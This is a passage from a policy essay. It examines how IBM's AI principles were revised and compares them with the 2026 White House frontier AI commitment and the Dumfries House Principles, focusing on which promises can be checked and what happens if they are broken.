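| Skills | IBM is investing in training for the workforce | No principle, though the page lists SkillsBuild as an initiative | Nothing left to check |

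The new wording of the purpose principle would be very hard to break, since even a calculator or a forklift truck augments human capabilities. Under the older wording, someone could at least ask whether a product had taken over thinking that a person used to do. IBM added that technology should let people take on more valuable tasks, which is closer to a claim about jobs. In the call-centre example, a researcher could ask the 80 remaining agents whether their work had improved. The 20 who lost their jobs would have no complaint under this clause, because it doesn't promise that everyone will get more valuable tasks.

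The data clause lost the most detail. In the older text, IBM states that it has never given client data to a government under a bulk surveillance programme, and that it will take steps to challenge orders that forbid it to tell a client about a request. A leaked document could prove the first statement false, but nobody could disprove the new clause this way because IBM doesn't define "responsible". However, the new clause is not limited to clients, so the people in IBM's face dataset, for example, could at least argue that the collection had not been responsible. The page also calls for AI systems to protect consumers' privacy and respect copyright.

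The new page omits IBM's promise to name its major data sources. IBM can decide who counts as "relevant stakeholders" and what counts as "information about development", so an answer like the one it gave NBC in 2019, that its face data came "from various sources", might be enough. The new clause on AI use is better in one way, because it specifies who should be told, and any user can see whether a chatbot identifies itself. But it leaves out people who never interact with the system, such as a loan applicant whose file a bank scores with software.

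IBM's promises have also become statements of belief, much like Microsoft's in 2018. Several of the older clauses begin with "IBM will" or "we will", whereas the principles on its current page use "should", with technology or AI systems as the subject.

A simple explanation for this is that IBM's board now also covers quantum computing, and a text about all technology has to be vaguer than one about AI. That would account for the broad headings, but IBM could have kept its specific promises about AI underneath them. Cost is not an obvious explanation, since IBM had already named its data sources for Granite 3.3, and doing so helped it sell the model.

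### The White House commitment of September 2026

Companies have also begun to issue principles jointly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. IBM and Microsoft did not sign it. The meeting followed a series of security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over which OpenAI faces a lawsuit.

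Duball summarises the commitment's four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They will give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Outsiders will evaluate the models, and an independent board-level committee will review reports on the controls.

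Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. But in early December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences of missing a deadline are unknown.

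The lists of 2016 to 2018 had no such deadlines. On 1 February 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies who sits on its committee, and would learn something even if a company didn't answer. But the commitment covers teams, controls and evaluations, and names no product that a company promises not to build, so a company could meet every deadline and release the same models it would have released anyway.

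The agreement is also relevant to Wagner's worry that ethics takes the place of law. Duball describes it as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Congress was already deadlocked, so the agreement didn't necessarily prevent a law, but it gave the administration something to cite. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters "this is a start".

### The Dumfries House Principles

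On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published ten principles for AI. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and Ditchley then worked out the text in confidential talks. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, along with academics, officials and charities.

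The principles that King Charles III and tech leaders unveiled repeat all three of IBM's themes from January 2017. They say AI "must serve human beings and the environment", should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and "can and should" expand fulfilling work and education. Other principles call for prudence at the frontier, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". The first principle, that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", is a belief and doesn't commit anyone to anything. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the text also asks developers to deal with "potential existential risks", which IBM's list did not mention.

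Reports conflict on whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in Ghana's New Statesman, reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists those three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the guidelines were "developed with" the companies. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support".

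The best evidence on whether companies signed the principles is the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It names participants but no signatories, and quotes an OpenAI executive who says "We welcome" the principles. Ditchley says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Until a signed copy appears, it is safer to call the companies contributors. The distinction matters because a company that later ignores the text could say it never agreed to it.

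| Text | Who made the commitment | Most checkable part | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2017 | IBM | Naming major data sources | None stated |
| Google, 2018 | Google | Building no weapons | None stated; staff protests |
| White House, 2026 | Six companies | Dated deadlines for teams and committees | Unknown |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | Unclear | Appeal to a human being | None |

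Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the right of appeal among the "practical implications" that come with each principle. If AI helped to make a very serious decision about someone's health, schooling, security or court case, that person should be able to ask a human to reconsider it. A patient could easily find out whether her hospital offers this. But the hospital would have to hear her appeal, and hospitals did not write the text. A developer could refuse to sell to hospitals that offer no appeal, but nothing in the reported wording requires it to.

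According to Thesis9, the principles are useful mainly because campaigners and regulators can quote them. Google's employees did this in 2019 with values the company had written itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries text but said that companies can't go on acting as if they alone decide what happens. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027.
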